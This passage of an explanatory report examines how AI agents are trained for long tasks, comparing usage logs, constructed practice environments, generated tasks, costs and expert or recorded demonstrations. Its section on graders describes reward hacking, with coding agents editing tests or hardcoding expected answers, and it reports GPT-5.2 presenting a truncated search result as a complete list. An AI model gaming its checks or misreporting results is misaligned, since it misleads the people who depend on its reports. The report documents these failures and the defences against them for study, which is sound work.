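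A recent comparison suggests that the distortion can be modest for broad types of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions. That is fairly close to the 27.6% of their time that Anthropic estimated researchers spend on it. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered ideas and data gathering more important to their results than data analysis, the work they bring to Claude most often.

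Censoring is also far from complete. In *Economic primitives*, Claude judged that 33% of the Claude.ai conversations and 51% of the API exchanges did not succeed, so people evidently bring plenty of work that the agent can't do. They also can't avoid problems they don't foresee. Someone who asks for a fix to the date test doesn't know that the test tool is broken, so the log will record the trouble anyway. Censoring therefore affects which tasks people choose much more than which unexpected problems come up during them.

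People also hand over longer tasks as agents improve, which the flywheel's proponents expect. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one request worth more than an hour of human work, and 25.6% had given it one worth more than eight hours. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) adds that a model estimated these times and that the sample came from users who allow training on their queries, so OpenAI may train on at least some of the long tasks. But the figures count users who have ever made such a request, so long requests could still be a small share of the log.

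### Could general skill be enough?

An experienced engineer who receives a strange file looks at its first few lines, searches for the format and tries a converter. An agent with the same habits wouldn't need to have seen that file in training. In the table above, only the rate of recovery matters, and an agent might raise it by practising on other unexpected situations.

Wang and colleagues' results give this some support. The benchmarks that covered 56.5% of work domains covered 85.4% of skills, because the same skills recur in many occupations. An agent that has never seen legal work has still practised finding and analysing information. But the skill categories are broad, with only 41 at the finest level, and an agent that can find information in general may still miss the right clause in a contract.

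Current agents also struggle with common tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) draws on two benchmarks for agents that operate computers, and the best agents complete fewer than half of the tasks on each. One benchmark uses copies of popular websites for errands such as ordering food, sending an email or booking a place to stay. These low scores count against relying on general skill to handle unusual situations, but they equally suggest that a lack of rare examples is not the main reason these agents fail.

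Sometimes only the user has the missing information, so the agent needs to know when to ask for it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A developer could presumably train an agent to ask more often without logs of every odd fact users might tell it.

General skill helps an agent least when nothing looks wrong. An agent can investigate an error message, but a tool that prints "success" after doing nothing gives it no reason to investigate. Examples of these silent failures would be especially valuable, and real use does produce them. But the log of such a session may also look like a success, because a user who discovers the problem a week later can fix it without returning to the session.

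## The case that constructed environments do most of the teaching

In a constructed environment, a developer can plant a silent failure and know where it is. For example, a practice task might include a tool that prints "success" without saving anything. The grader can check the folder where the file should be instead of relying on the agent's report. An agent that accepts the message scores zero, while one that checks the folder and saves the file another way scores one. After enough attempts, the model learns to check whether the file was actually saved.

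A developer can also give an agent practice tasks just beyond its current ability, long before any customer would trust it with such work. This would explain how an agent gains an ability that people haven't yet used, which the flywheel view does not.

Practice can also be very intensive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained an agent on a pool of nearly a million tasks. Reflection first fine-tuned the model briefly on an earlier version's successful attempts at tasks from this pool. The model then made over 100 million attempts of its own in four weeks, or roughly 100 per task. The median attempt took 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. Neither stage needed customers, and by the end the model solved 41% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long-horizon programming.

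OpenAI's progress also seems to support this case. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. They credit this improvement to the growth of reinforcement learning. However, those later stages may also have included usage data, so this history doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed on its own.

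### A bug in a repository

Public code histories are full of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and each fix can become a task. Reflection has an AI agent do most of the conversion. The agent takes the repository as it stood just before the fix and works out which other software the code needs. It then packages everything as a container, a frozen copy of a working machine, so that every attempt begins from the same starting state. The model's tools are usually a command line and a way to edit files.

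For the date test, the task might read "timestamps are wrong for users in Nepal". The grader runs tests that the model can't see. Reflection requires these tests to fail on the broken code and pass once the original fix is in place, and the fix must not break anything that worked before.

A task can meet these conditions and still be bad. The tests may require something that isn't in the instruction, such as a particular function name, so that a good solution fails. Or the tests may be too weak and accept a wrong fix, such as one that adds 5 hours and 45 minutes to every date in the program. Reflection uses one AI judge to look for reasonable solutions that the tests reject and another to look for wrong solutions that they accept. It also deletes the repository's later history so that a model can't look up the real fix.

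This kind of filtering removes most code changes. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, a yield of under 5%.

### A copy of an office program

One saved state of a code repository often supports a single task, but Barber and Denain found that a copy of an office program can support hundreds. In their example, engineers build a clone of Excel and load it with sales data. The task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The same clone can host tasks about budgets or payrolls. People with experience of that work usually write these tasks.

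Many office tasks have no single correct answer. For reports and presentations, Reflection writes a rubric, a weighted list of things the finished document should contain or avoid. An AI judge opens the files, checks the calculations against the sources and scores each item. The model gets a reward of 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Some environments simulate a whole company. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Surge AI built to train customer-support agents, a fictional seller of computer parts with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. The records include conflicting timestamps and missing entries. The search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for all of November's orders of one product, the model received ten, going back only to 18 November, and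 reported them as the complete list. The environment's grader detects this mistake, which a busy customer might never notice.

### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

Another reason Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3% is that a task the model never solves may be impossible. Some builders therefore ask a second person to solve the task without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with pass rates of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the ones that look impossible become learnable as the model improves. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might retire it.

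Some of Reflection's training tasks became too easy as its model improved. The model reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. One method of generating web-search questions was useful early on, but by the end most of its questions were too easy. Reflection also added harder software tasks late in the run. The model's DeepSWE score was 35% shortly before that change and 41% at the end, though more training on the old tasks might also have raised it.

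Developers can now make existing tasks harder automatically. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes adding further dependencies to a task, each of which requires its own work first. On one benchmark, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57%. Fine-tuning on traces from the harder environments improved all three models in the study. *SETA* (2026) makes each environment harder or easier depending on how well the model in training performs on it.

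If these methods keep working, a developer can keep practice slightly ahead of the model indefinitely, without waiting for customers to bring harder work.

### Generating tasks in bulk

Deleting a feature is one of the simplest ways to make a large programming task. In Reflection's version, an AI agent reads a working program, chooses a substantial feature, and removes its code and tests. It then writes a request for the feature as if nobody had ever built it. The rest of the program must still work after the deletion. The hidden tests must fail while the feature is missing and pass when the original code is restored. Other agents search the environment for leftover copies of the deleted code, since a model could paste them back.

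This method suits long-horizon training because a bigger deletion makes a longer task, and the developer knows that a solution exists. *Change2Task* (2026) gives an example from Towncrier, a program that compiles release notes. The method removes the option to file a note under a particular section by changing 121 lines in two files. Rolling the program back to an old version would also have removed everything added since. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of four models tested, solved 15.8% of 500 *Change2Task* problems within three attempts. These problems also included bug fixes and security repairs.

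Bugs are equally easy to manufacture. Kourabi and Patel list four methods from the SWE-smith project. A model can add a subtle error to a working function, or a program can make a mechanical change such as removing a loop. A model can also undo an old fix in the current code, or combine several small bugs into a harder one. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, a system in which agents break working machines to produce faults for other agents to repair. This partly answers the argument about rare situations, since no human task writer has to imagine each fault. But faults that agents cause on purpose may still differ from those that accumulate on a real office computer.

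*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create tasks that use business software by producing the correct answer before the question. An AI agent collects real data from the web on a theme, such as flight bookings, and writes tools for searching and changing the data. A program picks a chain of tools in which one tool's output can feed the next, and runs the chain. A model then writes a request that the chain's result would answer.

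These methods have greatly increased the number of available tasks. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reports that synthetic bugs expanded programming collections to tens of thousands of tasks, and that automated construction from real code then expanded them to on the order of a million.

### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, are the best public source on prices. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated tasks can be far cheaper, although its tasks were for training small models.

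| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task from a specialist supplier | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Generated task | about $0.20 | He and colleagues |
| Generated environment | about $4 | He and colleagues |

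A million tasks at suppliers' prices would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. Reflection bought some tasks, which it found difficult and well made but expensive, and built its own generators to get enough of them. The cheapest task isn't necessarily the best value, because a faulty one wastes the money spent on computing to train on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on.

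Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain repeat a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and would spend three to five times as much in 2026, which is well below $1 billion even at the top of the range. Wing VC also has a stake in the market, since it invested in a $40 million funding round for the environment builder Bespoke Labs, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

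Newer announcements suggest that the market is still growing. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments. Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations. These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion in 2025, and reports that OpenAI's president testified his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

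High spending shows that developers believe environments work, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. It is also a poor measure of how environments compare with usage data. A company with millions of users gets logs as a by-product of its business, so it would spend far more on environments than on logs even if its agents learned more from the logs.

### Do more environments produce better agents?

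Several experiments measure how agent performance changes with the number of training environments. Dong and colleagues trained small models on up to 1,978 environments and tested them on four kinds of tool use. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came within the first 500. However, the 18.4% is the score of Qwen3-8B before any of this training, which also included fine-tuning on 40,000 traces from another model, so some of the 20-point gain probably came from imitating that model.

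Comparisons that start above zero environments avoid part of this problem. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 422 environments raised scores on two outside benchmarks, from 35.0% to 37.5% on one and from 27.3% to 32.4% on the other. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on only 10 environments made a model considerably worse, probably because it learned the quirks of those 10. Training on 100 helped, and training on 526 helped more. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10.

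He and colleagues did the most careful work on what kind of variety matters. They measured error as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on test tasks, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here $D$ is the quantity they varied, $K$ is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $D$ becomes. A larger $\alpha$ means error falls faster as $D$ grows. They found an $\alpha$ of about 0.44 for the number of separate "worlds", such as different repositories or websites, about 0.25 for the number of tasks and about 0.11 for the number of attempts at each task. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the error above $L_\infty$, while doubling the tasks removes 16% and doubling the attempts removes 7%.

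They also ran a direct comparison with the same computing budget and 64 programming environments each time. The model solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories when all 64 environments were variants of one repository, and 26.1% when there were eight variants of each of eight repositories.

This result supports building varied environments instead of running more attempts in the same few. It also supports the case for real usage data, because customers bring their own repositories and business systems and so constantly supply new environments, whereas an environment builder has to find or buy them. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have even acquired failed startups for their private code.

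More variety doesn't always help when agents work from images, as they often do when operating a screen. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 visual environments and added them to a model's training in stages, with a fixed computing budget. Performance sometimes fell as they added more, and training on a chosen subset of 30 worked better than training on all 200. Training one model on a mixture of environments, rather than a separate model for each, lowered performance by 10.7% when the environments were presented as images, but by only 1.3% when the same information was presented as text.

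Skills can carry over to work outside the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model than those in the other experiments, on 1,000 tasks at the fictional computer-parts company. Its pass rate on 150 unseen tasks there rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside benchmarks, including one with long tasks across many programs. Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's realism and its expert-written rubrics, but Surge AI sells environments, so it has an interest in that explanation.

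*Beam Model Technical Report* describes wider transfer. For more than half of the reinforcement learning run, Reflection trained the model on no browsing tasks, yet the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning had probably included some web searching, so the model was improving an existing skill.

These experiments show that environments teach skills that agents can use elsewhere. None of them included an equivalent quantity of usage logs, so they don't establish that environments teach more than usage data would. Most also used small models and fairly short tasks, so the evidence is weakest for long tasks done by frontier agents.

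### When the model games the grader

Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent might edit the tests, or write a program that returns the expected answers without calculating them. Reinforcement learning then makes the cheating more likely. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

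Reflection checks its terminal tasks for exploits before training on them. It gives an AI agent a catalogue of known tricks, tells it to get full marks with a bad solution, and discards every task where the agent succeeds. During training, the grader runs on a separate machine that the model can't alter. An AI judge also inspects passing solutions and removes the reward if it finds cheating. These defences catch a lot, but Reflection had to keep updating the judge as the model found new tricks, so a grader that is reliable for one model may not be reliable for its successor.

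### Bad copies and artificial users

Clones can be poor imitations. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most people use AI to throw together "a buggy website which isn't useful". An agent that practises on such a site may learn to work around bugs that the real one doesn't have. This objection is weaker for programming, where the environment can contain the real repository and tools. For office software, vendors can help build the environments, and Google already owns Docs and Sheets.

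A cheaper option is to have a language model simulate the software's responses. Dong and colleagues warn that such simulators make things up. In their comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 23.9% on one tool-use benchmark, against 40.4% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B, although it did better than Qwen3-8B on another. Environments that run real code avoid invented responses because a program computes the result of each action.

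Cursor's engineers found that simulated users are harder to fix. In 59% of Reflection's general tool-use tasks, the agent has to question a simulated user, which either follows a script or is a model that reveals details when asked. When Reflection trained Beam to hold helpful conversations, it based its synthetic dialogues on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. So Reflection used some usage data to learn what people ask, even though it relied heavily on constructed tasks.

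Realistic users may matter less for long tasks that an agent completes alone. Someone who asks for a new payment system and returns six hours later has little influence on most of the steps in between. The initial request still needs the omissions and ambiguities of a real one, so Reflection deliberately leaves details out of some of its instructions.

### Quality at high volume

Barber and Denain heard that the hardest part of producing more tasks is keeping their quality high. Finding experts is fairly easy, but managers must check the experts' work and make sure a language model isn't doing it for them. NVIDIA, which promotes synthetic data, concedes that such data still needs human judgement and a connection to real sources.

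He and colleagues found limits to how much generated material is useful in training. They mixed generated and real material in different proportions and looked for the ratio at which success fell 5% below training on real material alone. That ratio was about nine generated to one real for environments, about three to one for tasks, and little more than one to one for traces. They suggest that the limit is highest for environments because running code exposes many errors, while a model's own traces repeat its mistakes.

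The usual response is to generate far more tasks than needed and discard most of them. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept one million. For office work, it had a different family of models review the tasks that passed its first checks, and kept about 42% of those. Targeting environments at what an agent can't yet do can also reduce the number needed. In *EnvHarness* (2026), an agent that collects written lessons from its practice scored 52.13% on SWE-bench Verified with 300 unmodified environments and 50.37% with 300 generated ones. It scored higher than both with 300 targeted environments.

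Practice aimed at an agent's weaknesses may teach it skills that customers don't need. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good task writer has to know "how people are actually using these tools". A developer can learn some of that from experts or public forums, but its own usage logs are the most direct source.

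## Paid expert demonstrations and recorded computer work

Reinforcement learning requires a model to succeed at least occasionally. Suppose a developer wants an agent to build a new payment system, and the current model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of including at least one success. If the model succeeded 3% of the time, that chance would be 86%. When the model can't complete a task, the developer can pay a skilled person to demonstrate it.

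Training on human examples can greatly improve a weak model. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. An open model with 32 billion parameters solved 3.0% of the tasks within 15 steps. After training on recordings of people using computers, along with a lot of other data, it solved 29.7%. A smaller model trained on the recordings solved 18.4% of tasks on a single attempt but 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. At least a fifth of the tasks therefore produced both successes and failures, which reinforcement learning can compare.

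A stronger model can also supply the first successes, as the teacher model did in *Orchard*. But a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy, so it needs people for work that no model can do. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers further behind tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. This gives them a different reason to buy demonstrations.

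### What the experts produce

Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. One founder says their main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire people itself.

For the payment system, a demonstration would record one successful attempt, including the original request, the starting code, each command and edit with its result, and the finished program. A rubric would instead list what a good payment system does, so it can be used to score any attempt. An attempt might earn three points for never charging a card twice and two for recording every refund, and lose five for storing card numbers unprotected.

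A rubric can also help before the model has fully succeeded at a task, because reinforcement learning can favour a failed attempt that earns four points over one that earns two. Reflection gave up this advantage in its office tasks by converting each total score into a pass or a fail.

OpenAI has also asked contractors for work they did in earlier jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a project with Handshake in which contractors submit finished files, such as code or presentations, with the request that prompted them. OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove confidential material. Outlook Business mentions both training and evaluation as purposes, but Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, mentions only evaluation.

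These files come from real jobs, and some may represent weeks of work. However, a request and a finished presentation don't show how the contractor found the figures or what they tried first. A developer can build a task and a rubric from the request and presentation, but can't fine-tune an agent on the unrecorded steps between them.

### Volume and price

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day per contractor, or about $1.5 billion a year in total. Mercor's own figure from May was over $2 million a day, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), so either payments roughly doubled in three months or the two figures measure different things. Contractors also write tasks and grade answers, and neither figure separates out the pay for demonstrations.

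Token Runner, citing the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, gives typical pay as $20 to $200 an hour. Mercor's listings offer $60 to $180 for finance work and $70 to $120 for machine learning. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) reports a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. Demand seems to have moved towards specialists. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 people, mostly generalist tutors, and said it would hire more specialist tutors.

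At $100 an hour, a demonstration of an eight-hour task costs $800 before any checking or supplier's margin. Ten thousand of them would cost $8 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But the price rises in proportion to the length of the task, and nobody could buy 100 million demonstrations, the number of attempts Reflection's model made in training. Demonstrations are therefore a practical way to begin teaching a model a long-horizon skill, but using them for all the practice it needs would be expensive.

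### Recording people at their computers

Wang and colleagues built software that records people demonstrating work in graphical programs. It runs in the background on the person's own computer and captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and text on display. The person then reviews the recording, writes an instruction describing the goal, and uploads both.

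One task can produce thousands of raw signals. Software merges these into a short list of actions, so that a string of key presses becomes "type this text" and a long mouse movement followed by a click becomes one click. It then pairs each action with an image of the screen just before it. For a click, the image has to come from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the correct button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

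The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks across more than 140 programs and 190 websites. Collecting it took six months and 634 part-time workers, including students and people recruited online. The dataset cost about $32,000, including about $20,000 for the recordings. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, the recordings cost about $9 per hour of work, far less than experts charge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may not have known the best way to do each task.

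The tasks in AgentNet are also short, averaging 18.6 steps and about six minutes each, so they provide little evidence about work that lasts for days.

Copying the recorded actions directly worked badly. A model trained that way on about 27,000 recordings solved 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. A model trained on about as many recordings solved 18.5% when the training also included a written explanation before each action, several earlier screenshots and some general training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the human actions and how much from the model's reasoning.

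Average performance across three benchmarks rose by 72% when Wang and colleagues increased the Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000, and by 125% when they increased the Windows and Mac recordings from 3,000 to 14,000. Both results are close to a square-root relationship, in which doubling the recordings raises the success rate by about 40%. The success rate can't keep rising this way for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

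The largest OpenCUA model scored 45.0%, a record for open models in 2025. Its training data included 8,000 traces that OpenAI's o3 produced with the help of another model, so that score isn't due entirely to human recordings either.

### Inferring actions from ordinary video

The internet has a vast number of videos of people editing films, writing code or playing games, but these rarely record which keys the person pressed. Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, tried to recover the missing actions and describes the resulting model, FDM-1, in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*.

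The company first trained an "inverse dynamics" model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings in which contractors' actions were known. The model infers what a person did at each moment from the screen before and after it. For example, if a K appears in a document, the person probably pressed the K key. Copying text is harder to detect because nothing visible happens until the person pastes it, so the model also uses later frames. It labels the obvious actions first, then uses those labels to infer the less certain ones.

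Standard Intelligence used this model to label 11 million hours of video, 275 times as much as the contractors had provided. Paying people to record that much would cost $550 million at $50 an hour. The company then trained FDM-1 on part of the collection to predict the next action from the earlier frames and actions. FDM-1 can take in about 1 hour 40 minutes of video at once. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* applies the same idea to video games, starting from 267 hours of recordings.

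Standard Intelligence also compared training on inferred actions with training on the contractors' real ones. Inferred actions gave better results on tests of mouse accuracy and operating an interface, but slower improvement on typing and verbal tests, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The model trained on contractor data soon began to repeat its examples, so the comparison covers only the early part of training.

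In demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app. All the measured results come from Standard Intelligence's own tests, so they can't be compared with OpenCUA's, and none of them measures whether FDM-1 can finish a long office task. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announces $75 million of new funding, the company says that computing power, not data, now limits progress in computer use. That may be true of mouse control, but it is less convincing for professional work, because few people post videos of themselves running a payroll or preparing a client's tax return.

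### Meta's recordings of its employees

An employer can record that kind of work, as Meta began doing in April 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative. In an internal announcement quoted by Business Standard, Meta said that models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as "choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts". Its ambition went beyond these brief actions. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta wanted agents to do most of the work while employees direct and review them.

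At first, employees could not opt out on their work laptops. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme, citing the risk that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta then suspended the programme, after about two months of recording. It was still suspended on 11 September, and Meta said that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

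Meta hasn't said whether it trained a model on the recordings, and Token Runner found contradictory accounts. The episode shows that a leading developer wanted this data badly enough to anger its staff, but it doesn't show that the data works. The recordings may also be hard to learn from. According to The Next Web, the software took only occasional screenshots, so a model may not be able to see what the person was clicking on. The OpenCUA method needs an image of the screen before every action.

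### How mistakes compound

An agent that has only learned to imitate may be unable to recover from its own mistakes. Such mistakes compound over a task, as do surprises that an agent can't handle. If the agent made one on 1% of steps, it would finish 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. To finish half of the 500-step tasks, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.14% per step.

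Imitation makes this worse because perfect demonstrations never show what to do after a mistake. Suppose the agent opens the wrong file. It is now looking at a screen that appears in none of its examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. In the extreme case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. If the chance of a first mistake at each step is $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong steps is

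$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\right) \approx \frac{\varepsilon n^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when $\varepsilon n$ is small. Doubling the length of the task then roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and 100 steps, the exact sum is about 37 wrong steps. An agent that returned to the right path after every mistake would average only one.

Wang and colleagues observed that small differences in the starting state can affect whether an agent completes a task. They ran one of their models 16 times on each task with its randomness turned off, varying only small details such as the system date. The model solved 20.1% of tasks on a single run but 38.6% on at least one of the 16.

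Real agents recover from some mistakes. On a test of individual steps, the 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA model chose an acceptable action 79.1% of the time. If every wrong action caused the task to fail, it would finish only 19% of seven-step tasks and 3% of 15-step tasks. On OSWorld, it solved 29.7% of tasks within 15 steps, and its successful attempts averaged about seven steps. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but many wrong actions evidently didn't stop it from finishing the task.

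An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would finish under 1% of 500-step tasks if it repaired none of its errors, and 61% if it repaired nine in ten. Demonstrations can teach some of this self-correction if they include mistakes. Earlier projects asked workers for flawless recordings, but Wang and colleagues allowed errors. A model compared the screen before and after each action and marked the wrong actions. Training skipped those actions but kept the corrections that followed, with written explanations of what went wrong. In a comparison on 17,000 recordings, training with this more reflective reasoning raised the OSWorld score from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that better self-correction explains the gain, although the explanations were also more detailed in other ways.

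The models were still poor at recovering from errors. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 improved the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 34.1% to 34.8%. This was partly because most of the tasks needed fewer than 50 steps, but agents also wasted the extra steps by repeating actions or failing to notice errors.

People's mistakes also differ from a model's. A person who mistypes a word deletes it, and a model can learn to do the same from recordings. But a person rarely clicks the same dead button 20 times, so few recordings show someone recovering from that. Reinforcement learning provides such examples because the model attempts the task itself, makes its own kinds of mistakes, and earns a reward only if it recovers and finishes. This is a good reason to use demonstrations first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

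Newer tools make that combination easier. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open platform that runs both kinds of training through the same software, with over 30,000 checkable tasks on desktops, browsers and phones. It reports that each kind of training improved open models.

### How close this comes to usage data

Recordings can capture much of the variety found in usage data. AgentNet's workers used their own computers and chose their own tasks within a list of about 200 programs and websites. About 31% of the tasks involved more than one program or site, although only 13% required professional knowledge. Recordings of employees should be more varied still, because employees don't choose their work to train a model.

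Recordings also capture work that usage logs miss, because the logs contain only the work that people are willing to give an agent. A recording of an accountant includes jobs that no agent can do yet, along with any odd files and broken tools the accountant encounters. A new company can also buy such recordings before it has any customers, which weakens the argument that only a popular product gives access to real work.

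But because a person does all the work, the recordings don't show how the agent fails or how a customer responds. An accountant working alone never has to explain a vague request to an agent, correct its first attempt or decide whether to trust the result.

Paid demonstrations usually come with clearer consent than usage data. AgentNet's workers signed a consent form and could inspect each recording before uploading it. Wang and colleagues note that requiring consent leaves out people who are unwilling to share their data. Usage data has the same bias when customers opt out. Consent is less clear for other recordings. Meta's employees at first had no choice, and someone who posts a coding video probably isn't thinking about training an agent. Even paid contractors may object to how a company monitors them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that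 the privacy group noyb filed five European complaints in October 2026 about Scale AI's platform for contractors. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators haven't found any wrongdoing.

Paid demonstrations are also easier to check. Reviewers rated every AgentNet task for clarity, variety and complexity, and an expert can test the payment system before a developer trains on the demonstration. A recording of an ordinary working day has no such check, so like a usage log, it may show an employee sending a spreadsheet without showing whether the numbers were right.

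## Using logs to decide what to train on

On an intermediate view, usage data mainly helps developers decide which practice tasks to build. They study logs to find out what people ask for and where their agent fails, and the agent then learns by practising in environments. Barber and Denain give Cursor as an example of a company that can build training tasks from user data.

Cursor's account largely fits this view. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model practised on a mix of tasks that Cursor chose to reflect the most common uses of its product. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Federico Cassano says that Cursor buys no environments because GitHub is full of repositories that a model can set up for practice. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training, calls learning directly from live users "the cherry on top".

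### Finding frequent failures

A developer can find common failures by drawing a random sample of sessions and having a model mark the ones where the user interrupted, repeated a request or undid an edit. Staff then group the marked sessions by cause and count each group. If the agent often changes code when the user only asked a question, the developer can build tasks that penalise this. Cursor has one set of tests for this fault and another for how the agent handles interruptions.

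The log must contain the request, the agent's actions, the tools' responses and the user's next message. It usually lacks the final outcome, and users may leave without complaining. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Nate Schmidt, an engineer at Cursor, studies what makes developers quietly switch models mid-task. Cursor offers models from several companies, so it can presumably see the switch, whereas a company that offers only its own models would see only that the session ended.

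Deciding what to train on doesn't require many sessions. If a failure affects 1% of sessions, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 examples, and the developer can estimate that the true rate is between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A million sessions would give a more precise estimate, but the developer would probably build the same training tasks.

### Writing tasks modelled on real requests

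Cursor builds the tasks in its private benchmark, CursorBench, from real requests by its own engineers. The benchmark measures agents, but a developer could write training tasks in the same way. Cursor's announcement of its Cursor Blame feature explains that it links each line of code to a summary of the conversation that led to it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes how Cursor uses these links to pair requests with the code that engineers eventually committed, then cleans the pairs.

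The resulting tasks differ greatly from public ones. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Yet the median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. One request consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, an engineer reports that a program fails even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search the program's logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool.

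A task writer needs the request, the code at the time of the request and the version the user kept. The opening request often omits much of what the user wanted. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built tasks from recorded sessions and found that 87.6% of them depended on something the user said after the first message. For single-session work, task descriptions based on the first message covered 49% of the requirements, compared with 78% for descriptions based on the whole conversation.

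Lu and colleagues therefore write the later requirements into the task, which makes grading fairer, while Cursor deliberately keeps its requests vague. A developer probably needs both kinds of task, and graders that accept any reasonable interpretation of the vague ones.

### Rebuilding the user's starting state

A developer can also try to recreate the situation in which the user made the request. Lu and colleagues used logs that linked each session to saved versions of the code. They grouped neighbouring commits that shared a session, had a model discard unrelated conversations, and split the rest into episodes with one goal each. For the date test, an episode would start with the code just before the fix and end with the fixed code.

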